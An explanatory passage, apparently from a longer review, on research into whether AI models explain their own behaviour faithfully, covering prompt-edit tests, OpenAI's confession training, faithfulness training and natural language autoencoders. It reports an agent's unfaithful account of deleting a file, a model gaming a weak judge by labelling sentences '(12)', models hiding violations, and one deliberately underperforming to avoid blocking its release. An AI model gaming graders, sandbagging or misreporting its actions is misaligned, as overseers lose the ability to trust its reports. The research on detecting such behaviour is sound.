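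Suppose the model would cite the date in 90% of replies if the date was the cause, and in 80% if it wasn't. One reply that cites the date then multiplies the odds that it was the cause by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Further replies may add almost nothing if they all come from the same mistaken theory about why people delete files. Claude's schoolbook account of addition could pass a test of consistency every time. Agreement between replies is even weaker evidence if the investigator has turned off the randomness in the model's output, because the replies will then be nearly identical anyway.

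A better test is to change the suspected cause in copies of the folder. The investigator returns the agent to the point before the deletion and runs it 30 times on each version.

| Change to the folder | Runs in which the agent deleted the file |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 30 |
| File renamed `rates_current.csv` | 23 of 30 |
| File shrunk from 300 megabytes to 1 | 3 of 30 |

The agent's explanation was plausible but unfaithful. The file's size mattered a great deal and its name apparently didn't, though with so few runs, the name could still have an effect of about 20 percentage points.

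This test can mislead when either of two causes is enough on its own. If the agent deleted any file that was large or looked old, renaming a large file would make no difference, and the name would wrongly appear irrelevant. Here, the shrunken file kept its old name and usually survived, so the name alone wasn't enough. The test shows what the agent tends to do from a given starting point, which may not be what it did in the run that caused the damage.

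Finally, the investigator gives the transcript to a different model and asks why the agent deleted the file. If the outside model also cites the date, this doesn't confirm the agent's explanation, since both models learned from similar text. If the agent had cited the size and the outside model had cited the date, the result of shrinking the file would have supported the agent's explanation. But the agent would have to explain its actions better than outside models in many such cases to show that it has privileged access.

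### Running the checks on real behavior

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the test of changing a supposed cause to see whether the behavior changes. A model answers each prompt 30 times. An investigating model then looks for unexpected behavior, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs. A complete investigation costs about $1–2.

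In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. Renaming either one alone also prevented most of the errors, so the two names together seem to have misled the model. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference.

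The researchers treat the measured results as reliable, but not the investigating model's explanations of them. They warn that many of these explanations, even compelling ones, are probably partly wrong or miss important causes. An edit can also change several things at once. The method identifies which parts of a prompt matter, but doesn't show how the network uses them.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior, then trained each to predict the other from the same data. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model could, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access. Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for the same two models when the edits only removed hints, so the effect may be fragile or need more training data to appear. Mayne and colleagues' results also suggest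 that any advantage is small.

### Rewarding only honesty

Developers can also train models to give better accounts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

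On tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting such failures during training. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

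*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares chances of success to explain why a model that cheats on a task may still confess. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But if the model can also fool the judge of its confession 50% of the time, confessing truthfully still earns more as long as that judge accepts true confessions more than 50% of the time. This should be easy for the judge, because it only has to verify one admitted fault instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

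The argument works for a model that knows what it did wrong. Most of the failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. A reward for honesty can't make a model report something it doesn't know, and a model may often not know what caused its behavior.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to report a failure outright rather than say it was unsure whether it had done anything wrong. In these cases, the more accurate confessions were also less hesitant. Greater thoroughness or greater honesty could produce this result, so the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

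Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, which checked whether the model would deliberately do badly because it had read that a score above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the apparent failures the researchers inspected, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

The researchers also gave confessions to a monitor, a model that had to detect whether something such as a hint had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought has no fixed list of topics, so it can reveal such problems.

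### Training on causes

To train a model to explain what caused its answers, developers need examples of correct explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, created examples by blanking out each word of an input in turn to find which one most affected the model's answer. They trained two older models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to name that word. In a test on the sentiment of short texts, blanking out the word the larger model named changed its answer 14% of the time before training and 25.5% after. Training on one style of explanation also improved others, such as rewriting a sentence to reverse the answer. Most of the explanations still failed the test, partly because blanking out any single word may not be enough to change an answer.

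In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to write explanations in sentences. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question, then rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it hadn't. The correlation between mentioning an inserted word and being influenced by it rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For inserted opinions, they report correlations of up to 0.664, but they give exactly the same figures for a different kind of training, so one set may be a copying error.

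In that other training, the models became fairly good at answering yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but they still didn't mention the insertion in their explanations. A model can therefore have the information and leave it out unless training rewards including it. The rewarded explanations also became shorter, which made them less likely to mention something irrelevant but may have removed context that readers need.

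Training can also make its own examples out of date. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li argues that people should be able to ask a model about its workings, but notes that training it to explain its behavior may change that behavior. Cheah and colleagues determined in advance which insertions had changed their models' answers, so some of the improvement they measured may come from the models' behavior moving toward those earlier results.

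Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model trained to explain itself using examples from an earlier version often describes its current behavior instead, an effect they call introspective coupling. They trained Qwen3-8B to report how its answer would change without a hint, using examples from the original model, and also trained it to keep behaving much as before. Its behavior still changed slightly, so some of the original examples were wrong about the new model. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behavior 79% of the time. In similar experiments on moral judgments and refusals, the figures were 82% and 63%.

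The effect reversed when the model wasn't trained to keep its behavior stable. It persisted when the examples came from Llama, although Llama's and Qwen's correct explanations agreed only 53% of the time. But the share of explanations that matched Qwen's own behavior fell from 88% to 69%.

When changes to the coupled model's activations altered its answers, they also tended to alter its explanations in the same direction (r = 0.89). This suggests the model uses some of the same computation for both. For example, it might work out what it would answer without the hint and report the result. Such a report would be useful even if an outsider with the same training could do equally well. Guo and colleagues trained each model on only one kind of question, and they don't know whether broader training would have the same effect.

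Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write free-form explanations of a wide range of behavior. The explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled strong models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Their results for Qwen3-8B show how such training can fail. Before training, the model almost never attributed its moral judgments to the user's stated opinion. Afterward, it did so in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its judgment, but also in 82% of cases where it hadn't. The model had learned to make the admission without learning when it was true. Ferrara's model learned to report changes to its activations perfectly, but its task was much narrower.

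### Turning activations into prose

Some researchers try to translate a model's activations into English instead of relying on the model's own account. Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders for this purpose in 2026. Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe how they work in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. One modified copy of a model writes a short description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and a separate penalty keeps the writing close to ordinary English, so the text is fluent by design.

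Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be false even if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. Suppose the tool writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to identify the activation, so the part about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction any worse. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him, but whose description doesn't establish what he did that night.

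This argument is conceptual, but experiments broadly support it. The tools often identify content well. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. The tool recovered the word for most of these models by describing how their activations differed from those of the original model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that such a tool may just rewrite the surrounding text without using the activation. A word that the model never writes is a good test of this, provided the word can't be inferred from the text.

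The tools do much worse at explaining behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change what the model did. Neither descriptions of the model's activations nor two other tools that read activations improved Claude's predictions. The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior. But when an edit did change the behavior, the text explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

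Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a tool's descriptions of a model's activations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in the tool's training but not later, and none of the changes they made to the tool helped much. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint.

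They also tried penalizing the tool for false claims throughout training. Its descriptions then contained fewer false claims, but apparently because they had become vaguer and more hedged rather than more informative. Penalizing false claims only briefly, at the end of training, made the descriptions more accurate with little added vagueness.

Readers may also find predictions in these descriptions that the tool wasn't trained to make. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai extracted predictions about stories a model was about to write, and 39.2% of them didn't match the stories. Bai also found that the tool's text, the model's own reports and another activation-reading tool often disagreed, so none of them is a safe standard for judging the others.

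The tools' developers recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways. For the deleted file, such a tool might report that the agent was processing a large file and a storage limit, but the investigator would still have to shrink the file to find out whether that was why the agent deleted it. The tools may also be less useful for suggesting hypotheses than they seem. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an autoencoder had helped researchers find the cause of a model's behavior, and in each one Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone.
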